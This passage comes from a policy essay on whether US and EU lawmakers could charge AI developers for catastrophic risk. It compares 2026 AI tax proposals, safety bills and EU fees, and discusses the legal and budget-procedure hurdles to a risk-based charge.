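Sammet and Wale acknowledge that their data tax could protect companies that are already ahead. The government could not tax models that OpenAI trained before the law passed, while every new competitor would have to pay. A large company can also find $2 billion more easily than a new one. Faivre and Cen add that AI companies have the money and expertise to lobby for exemptions, which may protect the strongest companies and shift the cost to smaller ones.

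Exempting small companies from the charge would be a poor way to handle catastrophic risk, because a small developer can own a dangerous model and is more likely to be unable to pay damages. Some existing rules nevertheless depend on company size. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, a 2026 draft of a federal AI law would cover only developers with gross revenue above $50 million. It would be better to exempt models that are too weak to cause a catastrophe, whoever builds them. A new company with a powerful model would then have to persuade investors to pay the charge. They might refuse if the project would not earn enough, but the charge is meant to stop such projects.

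### What lawmakers want to tax

American politicians proposed many AI taxes in 2026, but none of the prominent ones sets its rate by the risk of catastrophe. In August, House Democrats Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs introduced a bill that would charge a company 2% of the value of its tokens or 3% of its AI revenue, whichever is more (Osmonbekov, 2026, *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs*). The rates would increase if unemployment rose above 5%. The next table compares the bill with other plans that Osmonbekov or Faivre and Cen describe.

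| Plan | What it would tax | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| House token tax bill | Tokens or AI revenue | Jobs in construction, infrastructure and care |
| Senator Bernie Sanders's American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act | OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, through a one-time 50% tax paid in shares | Giving the public a stake in AI companies |
| Senator Mark Kelly's AI Horizon Fund | Contributions from technology companies | Workers, infrastructure and environmental costs |
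| Senator Elizabeth Warren's AI tax | AI companies, partly by data-centre energy use | Investment in workers |
| Senator Ron Wyden's plan | Data centres | Displaced workers and affected communities |

Under the House bill, a company with $10 billion in AI revenue would owe at least $300 million regardless of its safety record. If its next model could design a pandemic virus but unemployment stayed at 4%, its tax rate would not change. Sanders's tax would give the public half of each company and perhaps some influence over safety. But the companies would owe the tax only once, so they could not reduce it by being more careful later.

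Ramzanali's list of 34 taxes, published in October 2026, shows the same pattern but covers more ideas. Ten of the taxes apply to data centres, two to chips, three to data, ten to AI companies and products, and four to automation. The other five are general reforms, such as higher taxes on wealth. Ramzanali mentions several purposes besides raising money, including discouraging layoffs and speculative investment, making data centres pay for the costs they impose on their neighbours, and limiting companies' power. No tax on the list is named for catastrophic risk. Several could apply to the same companies as an upfront charge would, but they would tax things such as tokens or electricity rather than the risk of catastrophe.

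Some existing proposals reward companies for better behaviour, though not for reducing catastrophic risk. The Tax Foundation, a research group, describes a plan by Senator Mark Warner to restrict a tax break for AI data centres. Companies could keep the full break if their buildings earned one of the two highest ratings for energy and environmental efficiency. A safety rating could work the same way if lawmakers trusted one as much as they trust the building standard.

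States have acted faster than Congress on the local costs of data centres. Faivre and Cen report that Virginia's lawmakers approved what appears to be the first American tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use. Electricity use is easy to measure, but it is an even worse measure of catastrophic risk than training compute, because it includes power for ordinary cloud storage and video streaming.

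In *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here*, Gordon and Patel include global security among the concerns that lawmakers hope taxes will address. But they complain that the debate has moved on to choosing a tax before anyone has settled what it should achieve. For example, the economist Simon Johnson supports a compute tax as a way to slow automation, according to the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group that opposes such taxes. A government could tax the same compute to reduce catastrophic risk, but the right rate would be different.

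### Do safety laws charge for risk?

Laws and bills that deal directly with catastrophic risk mostly rely on reports, audits and penalties. U.S. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in 2026 after working on it with Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would require developers to publish safety plans, report on models before deploying them and give notice of serious incidents, according to a statement of support published by Capitol Releases.

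An earlier draft would have authorised $100 million a year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. It would also have had the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, license private auditors. If developers had to cover the $100 million, they would be paying cost-recovery fees, not charges for risk. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reports that the draft included a penalty of $1 million per violation, but a developer that obeyed the law would owe no penalty, however much risk remained.

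New York's RAISE Act puts the state's Department of Financial Services in charge of overseeing large AI developers. The department normally charges the companies it supervises for the cost of supervising them. Such a charge would be higher for riskier developers only if they took more work to inspect.

The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models that break its rules. It does not charge developers for the risk that remains when they comply. Under a separate law, the Digital Services Act, the EU charges the largest online platforms and search engines a supervision fee. The fee covers the regulator's costs and cannot exceed 0.05% of a company's worldwide net income, so a company that makes a loss pays nothing. In 2025, an EU court annulled the fees set for Meta and TikTok because the European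 Commission had set out its calculation method in the wrong kind of legal act.

### Could an American agency set the rate?

An American regulator would need a new law from Congress to charge developers for expected harm. A general law allows federal agencies to charge fees for services, but the Supreme Court ruled in *National Cable Television Association v. United States* (1974) that such a fee should reflect the value to the person who pays it. An agency could therefore charge a developer for processing its licence application, but not for danger to the public.

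Congress can let an agency set the rate if the law gives it enough guidance. In *Skinner v. Mid-America Pipeline* (1989), the Supreme Court upheld fees that paid for the government's pipeline safety programme. The transportation secretary could base them on a pipeline's length, the volume it carried or its revenue, but the total could not exceed 105% of the programme's budget. The court said the same test applies whether a charge is a fee or a tax. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), it upheld a levy on telecommunications companies that had no fixed maximum rate, because the law described what the money was for and limited the total to what was sufficient for it.

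Both laws tied the total to the cost of a government programme, but an upfront charge would depend on harm that may never happen. A court might accept expected harm as enough guidance. However, the forecasts described earlier imply industry-wide charges of about $110 million to $5.5 trillion a year, and developers would surely argue that no agency should have that much discretion. Congress could strengthen the law by fixing the value assigned to each disaster, the method for estimating its probability and a maximum rate, but it would then have to make some of the most disputed choices itself.

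### Is a tax easier to pass?

Most bills need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, in which opponents prevent a final vote. Congress can pass taxes and spending by simple majority through a procedure called budget reconciliation, which Faivre and Cen consider an important advantage of taxes over other AI rules. But the Senate's Byrd rule lets members remove any provision whose effect on the budget is incidental to its policy purpose. Because of this rule, senators who wanted to ban state AI laws in 2025 rewrote the ban as a condition for receiving federal broadband money, according to *The moratorium fight continues*, an issue of the AI policy newsletter Transformer.

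A fixed tax on compute or revenue would fit the budget reconciliation process well. A risk-based fee would be harder to pass this way because it needs a regulator with the power to inspect developers and judge their precautions, and the Senate could strike out those powers as policy. The fee itself might also look like policy, since it would raise less money as developers reduced their risks. Congress could try to use reconciliation to pass a tax based on risk scores from an existing body, such as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, but that body would still need the authority and staff to produce them.

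Even a simple majority may be hard to find. Thomson Reuters' *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert* describes concern that restraining AI would help China, though President Trump has said that AI companies should give something back to the public. Voters seem more willing, as Ramzanali cites an October 2026 poll in which 64% of voters in presidential battleground states supported new taxes on AI and large technology companies. That support could help pass a flat tax, which would collect money from developers without making their systems safer.
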